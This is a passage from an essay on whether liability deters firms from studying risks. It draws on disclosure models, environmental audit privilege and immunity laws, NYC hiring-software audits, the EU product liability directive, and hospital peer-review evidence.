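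If firms must disclose their results, customers can infer that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they treat its paint as average and it earns $64m. A firm that tests earns either $100m or $36m, an average of $68m, so testing is worth $4m to it.

When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets a bad result says nothing. If two-thirds of the firms have tested, half of the silent firms are hiding bad news. Customers therefore put the chance that a silent firm's paint is harmful at 75%, and the firm earns only $49m. A firm that tests earns $100m if the result is good and $49m if it is bad, for an average of $74.5m.

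| | Firms must disclose results | Firms may keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a good result | $100m | $100m |
| Profit after a bad result | $36m | $49m |
| Profit without testing | $64m | $49m |
| Average gain from testing, before its cost | $4m | $25.5m |

The freedom to hide a bad result accounts for $6.5m of the $21.5m difference. The other $15m arises because customers are suspicious of a firm that stays silent, which makes it expensive for an honest firm not to test. Real customers may be less suspicious. If they assume that an untested paint is safe, as Wagner thinks they often do, a firm gains nothing by testing if it is allowed to keep the result quiet, and loses an average of $32m by testing if it must disclose the result.

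Society can be better off with or without a duty to disclose, so Polinsky and Shavell don't conclude that governments should abolish such duties. If a test costs the firm less than $4m, the firm runs it under either rule, and the duty means that customers hear bad results as well as good ones. If the test costs $10m, the firm runs it only if it may withhold the results, and customers then hear about good results but not bad ones.

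Their model also leaves out the possibility that a firm might fix its product after finding a bad result and keeping it to itself. In the model, the firm chooses its precautions before it learns how harmful the product is. If it could change the paint afterwards, and had some reason to, undisclosed research might still prevent injuries, which would strengthen the case for letting firms keep quiet.

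Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Customers in the model know they will receive full compensation, so they don't care how harmful the paint is, and the firm loses nothing by telling them. It still has a reason to test, because it needs to know its future legal costs to set the right price. Under negligence, firms in the model take enough care to avoid paying damages, so the two rules still have different effects.

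The finding for strict liability depends on every victim being fully compensated. When only one victim in twenty can prove the case, as with the sealant, customers bear most of the harm. Publishing a bad test result then reduces sales and helps people sue, so a firm that would have to publish it has another reason not to run the test.

### Old studies in company files

The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to immediately report new information that a chemical presents a "substantial risk" to health or the environment. A company without such information has nothing to report under that section.

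In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a one-time amnesty to collect studies that companies should have submitted years earlier. Companies had told the agency that its penalties were an obstacle. A firm that searched its old files and found a reportable study could face a very large fine for reporting it late. In the notice launching the amnesty, EPA (1991) said that it hadn't changed its reading of the law but wanted to encourage companies to audit their files. That April the EPA revised the terms, urging companies to submit studies as they found them and offering extra time to those with many records to review.

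The companies' complaint is plausible, though they wanted lower fines. It concerned a regulator's penalties, not lawsuits, and those penalties discouraged companies from rereading studies they had already done. Studies submitted under an amnesty like this can show how much companies found and did not disclose, but not how much they chose not to investigate.

Comparing chemicals under different legal duties is more informative. Makers of drugs and pesticides generally have to test before they sell. The National Research Council's 1984 survey found health information on the ingredients of these products much more often than on chemicals without such requirements, although many of those chemicals were already subject to section 8(e)'s duty to report. Some of the gap would exist anyway, because people swallow drugs and farmers spray pesticides on food. But the duty to test probably accounts for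 much of it, since a duty to report gives a company little reason to start a study.

However, legislators can't simply require every useful test. Polinsky and Shavell leave testing requirements out of their analysis because a government that doesn't know what a test would cost a firm can't tell whether the firm should run it. Dana doubts that regulators could keep up with nanotechnology, where companies understand their materials long before officials do. A testing requirement can also lead firms to withdraw products. Wagner quotes the legal scholar John Applegate, who notes that owners of marginally useful pesticides may give them up rather than pay for expensive research.

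Disclosure requirements work better when a company can't avoid knowing about the risk. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to disclose their use of chemicals that cause cancer in animals. A business can't escape this duty by declining to study a chemical, because somebody else has already done the animal tests. Wagner cites an analysis by David Roe, who argues that the law led Californian industries to cut these chemicals significantly compared with the rest of the country.

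### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires some employers both to investigate a risk and to report what they find. An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for bias by race and sex. The employer must then post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

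The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. The city doesn't require a particular ratio, but under a long-standing rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. An audit that finds a low ratio can therefore help someone bring a federal discrimination case, and no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish such an audit.

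For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

*Null Compliance* argues that employers have a strong incentive to remain ignorant. The theoretical maximum penalty for breaking the law is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. The counts fit that argument but don't establish it, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have done the audit, and so know the results, but decided that publishing them was too risky.

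Employers can also decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, depending on how much influence they say it has. An employer worried about an audit can keep the software and describe it as one factor among many. As a result, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, which is the situation the study's title refers to.

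The New York State Comptroller's office later audited the city's enforcement for the period from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, a firm that sells bias audits. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. The Comptroller said the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to a statement reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

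Much of the silence may therefore have been unlawful, though nobody has established how many of the silent employers avoided an audit and how many hid one. The audits that did appear look like voluntary disclosures. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a government that requires disclosure can find out what firms know through subpoenas or testimony under oath. But New York's law relied on complaints and gave the city's enforcement agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, so employers could publish good audits and withhold bad ones. Selective publication would explain the high ratios, but so would fair software, or vendors who adjust their products to clear 0.8.

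### Europe changes who has to prove what

The EU's new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has ruled under it yet. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable without fault. It also covers software. Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured them, but the new rules give them more help.

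Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. The order covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the rule penalises a company for hiding a study but not for never doing one. The company may have to compile or classify material it already has, according to the EU directive's preamble, but the disclosure rule doesn't require it to run a new test. For a manufacturer that has never faced American-style discovery, an unfavourable internal study could become a greater legal risk than it used to be.

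The law also makes it riskier for a company to have no study. If scientific or technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, the claimant needs to show only that this is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. A company that has done no research will have little evidence to rebut it with. Courts must also presume a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Under the preamble, this includes products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation, so a company can't protect itself by leaving out the log.

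The directive also shifts the burden of proof when a company hasn't run a test. In the United States, the plaintiff has to show what the test would have revealed, whereas in Europe the manufacturer must prove, as a defence, that scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The benchmark is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. If a suitable test existed and the company didn't use it, the defence should fail. A company might still argue that a hazard nobody had studied was beyond accessible knowledge, and the courts will have to decide whether to accept that. Member states can also withhold the defence, at least for some products.

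How much this encourages testing will depend on how often claimants win without the company's own research. In the sealant example with past harm, their success rate would have to rise from 5% to above 50% before the company gained by testing. The new presumptions might raise it that far for a complicated product already suspected of causing injuries. They will help much less with an illness that nobody has connected with the product, because the claimant can't show even a likely link. The right to compensation also normally expires 10 years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to emerge, so the directive gives a manufacturer no financial reason to find out whether a chemical causes cancer after 30 years.

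## Compare firms with and without legal protection: environmental audits

During the 1990s, about half the American states began giving companies legal protection when they checked their own pollution. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether liability discourages firms from investigating risks, because economists could compare similar factories under different laws, before and after the laws changed. A single state's law matters more to a factory than to a manufacturer that sells nationwide, because the factory stays in one place and, in most states, the state's own agency enforces the federal rules on hazardous waste.

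In an environmental audit, a company checks whether its own sites comply with environmental law. Audits can be large. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at four Texas plants, which produced at least four million pieces of data. An audit also leaves a record, like the scooter memo. Regulators may obtain it, and an employee who has read it can leak it or testify about it.

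### Coors reports itself

The brewer Coors paid for a costly audit of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that beer spilled during production was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. After Coors reported this to the state, Colorado's health and environment department sought more than $1 million in fines based on the disclosure. Pfaff and colleagues say the department would never have known about the violations without the audit.

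Cases like this led to calls for legal protection. Oregon passed the first law in 1993, and Colorado passed its own the next year. But the Coors case is ambiguous evidence of a chilling effect. Coors did the study and reported it before any such law existed. The fine gave other companies a reason not to do the same, but we can't tell from this case how many were deterred.

States offered two kinds of protection. Audit privilege keeps a company's audit report out of court or away from regulators. Lawmakers copied it from the rule that protects hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors. Audit immunity waives or cuts penalties for violations that a company finds and reports itself. Coors needed immunity because it had volunteered its findings. Privilege is more useful to a company that doesn't want to disclose its findings.

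Guerrero (2011) explains in *Essays in Regulatory Economics* that a company typically loses privilege if it fails to correct the violation diligently. Without this condition, a company like the sealant maker could keep its study secret and keep selling the dangerous formula.

The EPA opposed the state laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that passed such laws. Critics among regulators and environmental groups argued that privilege would let companies hide environmental crimes and that immunity would remove their reason to prevent pollution.

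EPA instead offered to reduce fines. Its audit policy, finalized in 1995, divides a fine into two parts. The "economic benefit" part takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and the "gravity" part is the punishment. EPA drops the gravity part entirely if the company finds the violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days (originally 10), normally fixes it within 60, and meets several other conditions. If the company finds the violation some other way but still meets the other conditions, EPA cuts the gravity part by 75%. Violations that caused serious harm don't qualify, and the company has to hand over any documents EPA asks for.

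The company always pays the economic benefit part of the penalty. Otherwise, as Pfaff and colleagues point out, it could switch off a smokestack scrubber every January, claim to discover the problem every November, and keep the savings.

### The unreported batteries

EPA judged its policy a success because companies used it. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But EPA described 600 of these violations in a newsletter, and 511 of them were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

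Pfaff and colleagues used EPA's case files from 1994 to 1999 to compare the violations companies had reported under the policy with those EPA had found by its usual methods. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of those EPA found. The average fine was $5,674 (before any discount) for self-reported violations, $17,800 for violations EPA handled in its own administrative courts, and about $527,000 for those it took to federal court. Fines for self-reported violations were also lower under nearly every individual law.

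The design of the discount may explain this. Suppose a company has found a violation that carries a total fine of *F*. A share *x* of the fine is punishment, and EPA has a probability *p* of discovering the violation by itself. If the company reports, it pays *F*(1 − *x*). If it keeps quiet, it pays *pF* on average. So it reports when

*x* > 1 − *p*

Whatever the size of the fine, a firm gains by reporting a violation if the punitive share of the fine is greater than the chance of not being caught. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not sending in its forms, and the punitive part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so reporting was worthwhile even if EPA had only a 3% chance of finding out. A factory that has saved $500,000 by running without a filter, and faces a total fine of $1 million, should report only if it thinks EPA is more likely than not to catch it.

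Another, less innocent explanation is that companies confess to small violations to distract inspectors from large ones. Pfaff and colleagues call such confessions "red herrings", but they couldn't tell from the files which explanation was right.

The case files also leave out anything a company found and didn't report. If an audit led a factory to replace a leaking valve and the factory told nobody, the audit would have done what EPA wanted but would not appear in the count. The battery cases are therefore good evidence of what companies report, but weak evidence of how hard they look for problems.

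### Companies confess when they expect a visit

Several researchers have studied which companies report their own violations. In a 2005 case-control study, Stretesky and Gabriel compared companies that had disclosed violations of the Clean Air Act with companies whose violations regulators had found. The disclosers were more likely to come from industries and regions with many inspections. Every company in the comparison had a known violation, so the study provides no evidence about companies that never looked for one.

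Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled out their industry for attention. In a later paper, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), they summarise these findings and conclude that companies report themselves when they fear getting caught. EPA sometimes makes the threat openly, as when it wrote to small steel mills urging them to disclose violations before it began inspecting more mills.

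Inspectors presumably visit the places where they expect trouble, so some of these facilities may have had more to report. Still, the results fit the theory that a company looks harder for problems when outsiders are likely to find them anyway. The chilling effect comes from the chance that the company's own audit will reveal a problem to inspectors. A government can reduce that chance by forbidding inspectors to read audits, even while it sends more inspectors.

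Disclosing a violation also makes a facility less likely to be inspected, a reward that isn't in the written policy. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, matched EPA's list of facilities that disclosed violations in 2001 with about 631,000 sites subject to hazardous-waste rules. Disclosure cut a typical site's chance of an inspection the next year from 1.87% to 0.04%. For a typical site with a recent violation on its record, the chance fell from about 15% to less than 0.1%.

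Such a large reward makes red herrings plausible, since a polluter could get a year of reduced scrutiny by reporting a missing form. Toffel and Short found a similar drop in scrutiny under the Clean Air Act, although there it was larger for facilities with clean records. They also found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to comply better. This is some evidence against the idea that most of them were using the reduced scrutiny to pollute, but companies that choose to report themselves may have been improving anyway.

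Stafford also compared the effects of the state laws on disclosure. Immunity roughly doubled the chance that a typical site would report itself, while privilege made no clear difference. This is expected, because immunity rewards companies for reporting themselves, while privilege only protects their files. However, only 325 of the 631,000 sites disclosed anything that year, and the effect of immunity was no longer statistically significant among the largest producers of waste.

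### Fewer violations where audits stay secret

Researchers need data on inspection results or emissions to tell whether the laws changed behaviour as well as paperwork. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, followed about 9,500 large hazardous-waste sites from 1992 to 2001. Because inspectors can only find violations at sites they visit, and they don't choose sites at random, she estimated the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation together.

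A typical site in her data under EPA's policy but with no state protection had a 31% chance of an inspection in a given year and an 18% chance of a violation. In a state with privilege, those figures fell to 28% and 15%. Adding immunity raised them to 32% and 16%. The estimated effect of immunity on violations is only one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The effect of privilege is more than three times its standard error.

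Stafford suggests that privilege led sites to do more audits, which caught problems before they became violations. The same figures would appear if nothing had changed at the sites but inspectors missed more violations because they could no longer read the audit reports. Her measure records only whether a site had any violation that year, so a mislabelled drum counts the same as a dumped one.

### Secrecy and forgiveness have opposite effects

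Emissions are a better measure. In *Self-Policing Statutes*, Guerrero and Innes (2013) used them to examine privilege and immunity separately. They found that privilege was associated with lower toxic pollution, while immunity was associated with higher toxic pollution.

Guerrero's dissertation contains a late version of the study with the full figures. The study covers 92 manufacturing industries across the fifty states from 1989 to 2003, and adds up the releases of 172 regulated toxic air pollutants that factories reported. It applies the two-state comparison from the scooter example to each industry in each state, and allows for changes that affected the whole country.

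Privilege in civil and administrative cases was associated with a fall in these emissions of about 35% of their average level, while immunity in the same cases was associated with a rise of about 27%. Privilege was also associated with 13% to 23% fewer government inspections, so closer policing doesn't explain the fall in pollution. Inspections rose under immunity, perhaps because regulators were trying to make up for the weaker penalties.

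Forgiveness could increase pollution even if it leads to more audits. Suppose a factory can spend $40,000 a year maintaining its valves, which cuts the chance of a leak from 20% to 10%. Inspectors discover half of all leaks, and each discovery costs the factory $1 million. Maintenance then saves the factory an average of $50,000 a year, more than it spends, so it maintains the valves.

If the state then grants complete immunity, the factory starts auditing, reports every leak and pays only for the $100,000 clean-up. Maintenance saves it just $10,000 a year, so it stops doing maintenance. Leaks become twice as common, and pollution falls only if the audits more than halve the damage from each leak.

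Under privilege alone, the factory still pays $1 million if an inspector finds the leak, so it has good reason to maintain the valves. Privilege removes only the risk that the factory's own report will prove the case. Guerrero and Innes (2008) formally model these incentives in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, an earlier version of the study. In the model, privilege still weakens the incentive to take care because inspectors learn less, and theory alone can't establish whether that outweighs the benefit of more audits. They hypothesized that privilege would reduce pollution and complete immunity would increase it, and the data supported both hypotheses.

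Of the 26 states that passed either law, 20 passed both, so most companies never had one protection without the other. Guerrero therefore interprets the 27% as the effect of adding immunity to privilege. Together, the two estimates imply that a state with both laws would have cut these emissions by only about 8%. For chemicals that cause cancer, privilege was associated with a fall of about 90% and immunity with a rise of almost 90%, so the two effects cancel out. Anyone who compared states with "audit protection" to states without it would probably have concluded that the laws hardly mattered.

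### How far to trust the pollution figures

The separate estimates depend heavily on the six states that passed only one of the two laws, and to some extent on states that passed them at different times. With only six such states, one unusual chemical plant closure, or one state tightening some other rule, could affect the result. It is also hard to believe that a rule about documents cut carcinogens by 90%.

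The estimates vary considerably between versions of the study. In Guerrero and Innes's 2008 version, which counted a wider range of chemicals, privilege was associated with a fall in pollution of about 16% and immunity with a rise of about 12%. State laws modelled on EPA's discount reduced pollution in that version but had no clear effect in the later one. The directions of the estimates for privilege and immunity were the same in both versions, and also when Guerrero analysed individual plants or counted only the most toxic chemicals. When he weighted each chemical by its toxicity, privilege no longer had a clear benefit, though he argues that the available weights aren't comparable enough to trust.

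Oddly, extending privilege to criminal cases cancelled about two-thirds of the fall in emissions, while extending immunity to them cancelled more than half of the rise. Guerrero suggests that criminal immunity strongly encourages managers to audit because they fear prosecution so much. This may be right, but he offers the explanation after seeing the result, and only eight states extended their laws in this way.

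States also chose their own laws. The study controls for each state's politics, income and spending, but lobbying for immunity might have been stronger in states whose factories expected their pollution to rise.

Another problem is that factories report their own emissions, often from estimates. A factory that audits more carefully may discover, as Coors did, that it pollutes more than it thought. Its reported emissions then rise even though its actual emissions have not. This would make privilege look less effective than it is. It could also explain some of the increase under immunity, if immunity led to many more audits.

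### The missing count of audits

If privilege reduces pollution by encouraging audits, companies must have been auditing less, or less thoroughly, when others could use the results against them. These studies are some of the best evidence for this chilling effect. They also suggest that companies were deterred mainly because the report could be used as evidence. Forgiving the violation as well seems to have done more harm than good.

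But none of these studies observed an audit. Companies don't have to tell EPA that they have an audit programme, and Stafford says no comprehensive data on such programmes exist. The table shows what her two studies and Guerrero's dissertation measured instead.

| State law | Sites reporting their own violations | Sites where inspectors found violations | Toxic air emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | No clear change | Down 3 percentage points | Down 35% |
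| Immunity | Roughly doubled, from a very low level | Up 1 point, possibly by chance | Up 27% |
| A state version of EPA's discount | Up slightly | Down 4 points | No clear change |

The table shows that using one measure in place of another would be misleading. Immunity was the more successful law and privilege a failure when judged by self-reporting, but the reverse was true when judged by pollution.

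In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures, an organisation that serves state lawmakers, compared auditing rates directly and found no significant difference between states with and without legal protection. Many of the laws were only two or three years old, and the comparison could have missed a small effect. It grouped privilege and immunity together, but since both should encourage audits, this shouldn't have hidden an effect on auditing, as it could with pollution.

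This result is hard to reconcile with a large chilling effect. In Stafford's data, privilege cut the chance of a violation from 18% to 15%, or by a sixth. If the whole fall came from sites that hadn't audited before, and an audit prevents half of a site's violations, a third of all sites must have started auditing because of the law. Even if an audit prevents nine violations in ten, the share would be almost a fifth. A survey would probably have detected a change that large.

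Perhaps the laws had less effect on violations than she estimated, or perhaps companies that already audited began to do it more honestly. An engineer who knows that no prosecutor will read her report can describe the worst valve on the first page. A count of audit programmes would not show this improvement, even though it could prevent a lot of pollution.

Asking companies hasn't settled whether legal protection leads them to audit more. Industry lawyers wrote in the 1990s that companies did too few audits because audits gave prosecutors a "road map", but the lawyers were arguing for protection at the time. EPA received favourable answers when it surveyed companies about its policy in 1999, but it surveyed only companies that had used the policy. Asking companies why they audit is also inconclusive, because a company can truthfully say both that it audits to avoid fines and that it would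 audit more if the results were secret.

The evidence therefore points to a real but probably modest chilling effect on environmental audits, though it isn't enough to estimate a percentage. Many companies audited without any state protection, and better tools for managing pollution were spreading in the same years, so auditing would probably have grown even without the new laws.

### A leaking valve and an unknown disease

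An environmental auditor usually knows what to look for. She might measure, for example, whether a valve releases more vapour than the rule allows. A toxicologist testing a floor sealant may not know which organ to examine or how many years to wait. The repair for a leak is often obvious, but the toxicologist's result could mean withdrawing the product.

The amount of money at stake also differs. An administrative fine for an environmental violation averaged $17,800 in the 1990s, while a study linking a product to a disease can bring claims from everyone who ever used the product. Inspectors can also measure a leak without the company's help, and each large site in Stafford's study had almost a one-in-three chance of an inspection in any year. Dana's wrinkle-cream company faced far less risk that outsiders would find a problem on their own.

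These differences suggest that the chilling effect should be weaker for audits than for research into slow-acting product hazards. If fear that records could be used against them discourages companies even from environmental audits, it could well discourage them from studying whether a product causes cancer. This inference is theoretical and doesn't extend to obvious hazards such as a weak brake cable.

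The Coors audit falls between the two. Its auditors measured vapour from a practice companies had thought harmless, which was closer to research than to checking a permit. Audits like that may be the most worth protecting, but the studies of state laws can't distinguish them from audits that look for unlabelled batteries.

Even if privilege worked for environmental audits, it might not work for products. An inspector who can't read the audit can still test the air, but a victim of a slow-acting disease may need the company's study to prove her case. It would also be harder to make protection depend on fixing the problem. A regulator can check that a company has replaced a valve, but may need another study to tell whether a new sealant is safer than the old one.

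## Compare hospitals and clinical researchers under different liability rules

The hospital rule that states copied for environmental audits originated in a judge's prediction about what doctors would do if patients' lawyers could read the doctors' discussions.

Frank Bredice died in Doctors Hospital in Washington in December 1966. His estate sued for malpractice and asked for the minutes of meetings at which staff had reviewed his death. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused. Judge Corcoran wrote that opening such meetings to discovery "would result in terminating such deliberations", because doctors wouldn't criticise a colleague if their words could be used in a malpractice suit. Some judges later extended the idea beyond medicine as the privilege of self-critical analysis, which keeps an organisation's candid reviews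 of its own conduct out of lawsuits.

Corcoran had heard one doctor testify and had read the standards of the national body that accredits hospitals. He didn't cite any hospital that had stopped or weakened its reviews because of a lawsuit. The standards also made his prediction, as he stated it, unlikely to come true, because they required staff to review deaths, infections and mistaken diagnoses at least once a month. A hospital that ended its meetings would have risked its accreditation.

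A more realistic danger was that doctors would keep meeting but say less. The accreditors probably wouldn't have noticed, because, according to Scheutzow's *State Medical Peer Review* (1999), they didn't assess whether a hospital's reviews had reached the right result.

### What later judges made of the prediction

Twenty years after Bredice, the University of Pennsylvania made a similar prediction about professors. The EEOC, a federal agency that investigates job discrimination, wanted to read confidential evaluations of scholars being considered for tenure. The university argued that evaluators would stop writing frankly and that weaker candidates would then get tenure.

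In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, the U.S. Supreme Court called this injury "speculative". Some universities didn't promise evaluators confidentiality. The privilege the university wanted would also have had exceptions, so evaluators could never have been sure of secrecy, and denying the privilege would leave them only slightly more exposed. The justices added that some evaluators might respond to exposure by supporting their opinions with specific examples, which would presumably make the evaluations more useful.

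Because a privilege has exceptions, a study that compares states with and without one measures the effect of reducing the risk of disclosure, not eliminating it. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's lawyer has a 30% chance of seeing her comments without a privilege and a 10% chance with one. The study then measures her response to a drop of 20 percentage points. If it finds no effect, she might still speak more freely under complete secrecy.

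Two years later, a federal appeals court considered a company's safety reviews. Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, had slipped on deck and badly hurt his back. He blamed oil leaking from a defective fitting and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The trial judge kept most of the minutes secret because of the supposed chilling effect, and the jury found for the company.

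In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial and held that routine safety reviews "will rarely, if ever, be curtailed" merely because a court might see them. It reasoned that companies do these reviews to avoid lawsuits and a bad reputation, and that carmakers had kept reviewing safety after the Pinto verdict. It also noted that the company had offered no evidence for its claim that it expected the minutes of its safety reviews to stay confidential.

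The judges had little evidence of their own. Carmakers still tested their cars after the Pinto verdict, but that doesn't show that they tested as much, or reported as frankly, as they would have without it. The Ninth Circuit did think that fear of disclosure was more likely to stifle an investigation after an accident than a routine review meant to prevent one. This fits the economic theory, because after an accident there is already somebody who may sue.

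That distinction doesn't hold for slow-acting hazards. A routine review of the floor sealant might reveal that it had been damaging customers' lungs for years. The company would then have investigated thousands of accidents without knowing they had happened.

Many federal trial courts now use a four-part test drawn partly from Dowling, according to *In re Block Island Fishing, Inc* (2018). A company that wants to keep a review secret must show, among other things, that disclosure would curtail the flow of such information. In principle, then, a company must prove the chilling effect in each case. Some companies do, and Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes Tice v. American Airlines, in which a court protected safety reports that the airline had commissioned from consultants.

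### Disciplined doctors in fifty states

*Hospital Quality Improvement* (Benson, Benson and Stein, 2016) reports that every state except New Jersey has some form of peer-review privilege, which keeps a hospital's internal reviews of its doctors out of malpractice suits. Most states also give the reviewers immunity from suits by doctors they have disciplined. Reviewers had reason to fear such suits in the 1980s. After doctors at an Oregon hospital moved to end Timothy Patrick's right to practise there, he sued, accusing them of trying to eliminate a competitor. A jury awarded him $650,000, which the court had to triple.

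In 1986 Congress gave reviewers federal immunity if they followed a fair procedure. The same law led to a national data bank. A hospital must report a doctor to it if it restricts the doctor's right to practise at the hospital for more than 30 days because of poor care or misconduct. Congress didn't create a privilege for the reviews themselves, but the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a narrower one for safety information that hospitals share voluntarily (The Federal Lawyer, 2013).

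Scheutzow used the data bank to test whether the state laws worked. Over five years in the 1990s, the general hospitals in her study reported 3,328 disciplinary actions. She sorted the states into four groups by the strength of their privilege, and similarly classified their immunity laws and penalties for failing to report. She controlled for differences between hospitals, such as whether they trained doctors and how many of their physicians were board-certified. If fear of lawsuits was holding back reviews, hospitals in states with stronger protection should have disciplined more doctors.

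They didn't. As Benson and colleagues summarise the result, the only measure that affected reporting was a strong penalty for failing to report.

This is evidence against a large chilling effect, but reports to the data bank are a poor measure of how well hospitals review their doctors. Scheutzow concedes that the best reviews may catch a doctor's problems early, so that the hospital can retrain him and has nothing to report. A hospital can also avoid a report by suspending a doctor for 30 days instead of 31. Public Citizen, a consumer group, describes under-reporting to the data bank as widespread. Environmental privilege also had no clear effect on what companies reported about themselves, although it was associated with lower pollution. For hospitals, the measure comparable to pollution would be the number of patients harmed, which the data bank doesn't record.

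She classified only New Jersey, Oklahoma and West Virginia as having no effective privilege, so the study mostly compares stronger privileges with weaker ones. New Jersey and West Virginia were also two of only three states with a strong penalty for failing to report. Fines of up to $10,000 could have offset any loss of candour there, which leaves Oklahoma as the only state with neither an effective privilege nor a heavy fine.

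New Jersey's experience still counts against the prediction that reviews would end. In *Christy v. Salem* (2004), the state's hospital association argued that hospitals wouldn't carry out reviews unless the law kept them entirely confidential. But New Jersey's hospitals had already been operating without a privilege statute, and US hospitals must have a peer-review system to take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

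Privilege cannot remove every reason doctors have to hold back in peer review. Scheutzow points out that a doctor who criticises a colleague may lose referrals. Reviewers also usually work at the same hospital as the doctor they are reviewing. In a survey cited by Benson and colleagues, 87% of hospitals used outside reviewers for less than 1% of reviews. A doctor who expects to share an operating theatre with the surgeon under review may say little even if she is certain that no lawyer will read the minutes.

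### A bad surgeon and a bad sealant

A hospital reviewing a surgeon faces some of the same incentives as the sealant company. Courts in many states hold a hospital liable if it carelessly lets an incompetent doctor practise there. In Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital, a 1981 case that Scheutzow cites, a Wisconsin court applied this rule to the appointment of an orthopaedic surgeon. A damning review gives the hospital actual knowledge of the danger, so its legal position is worse if it keeps the surgeon and he injures someone else. If it dismisses him, it loses the income from his operations, and his former patients may start to question the operations he performed on them.

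The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that patients can't sue a hospital for negligently letting a doctor practise there unless the hospital acted with malice. A Texas hospital that never looks closely at its surgeons has little to fear from such lawsuits. Under a similar rule, the sealant company paid only for dangers it knew about, and it didn't test.

But an injured patient usually has much better evidence than someone who breathed in sealant. She knows which operation she had, and her medical records exist whether or not the hospital reviews the injury. An expert can read them and say what the surgeon did wrong. The review might add ten percentage points to her chance of winning, compared with the 55 that the company's study added in the sealant example. If so, hospitals should be less afraid to investigate an injury than a chemical company is to study cancer, and a weak deterrent effect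 among hospitals doesn't show that the effect is also weak among chemical companies.

Manufacturers and hospitals also differ in who controls an investigation. A manufacturer's managers can cancel a study, while a hospital's managers have to hold reviews but depend on doctors to speak honestly in them. Those doctors gain almost nothing if the hospital avoids a future lawsuit.

### Telling the patient

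The threat of lawsuits is much weaker in Canada than in the United States. Canadian patients sue their doctors less often, and Canadian courts cap awards for pain and suffering. *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (Gallagher et al., 2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in Canada, Missouri and Washington state, with a response rate of 63%.

The doctors' attitudes were similar in the two countries. 98% supported telling patients about serious errors, though only 58% said they had ever done so. Canadians were somewhat more supportive, with odds about 1.4 times those of Americans after allowing for other differences. Support for disclosure was not associated with how likely doctors thought a lawsuit was. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that medical culture may be a bigger barrier than malpractice law.

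Almost any doctor will tell a survey that patients deserve the truth, and when 98% agree, the answers can vary little with the law. The survey also asked about errors that doctors already knew of, so it is evidence about sharing findings. A hospital could be open about obvious mistakes while doing little to discover less obvious ones.

In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate injuries promptly, tell patients what they had found, apologise, and offer compensation when their care had been at fault. They defended cases when they thought their care had not been at fault. This policy should have been expensive if candour is as dangerous as lawyers often say.

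Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, used data from 1995 to 2007 and found that claims instead fell after the programme was fully running. The average monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, the rate of lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75, and average liability costs by 59%.

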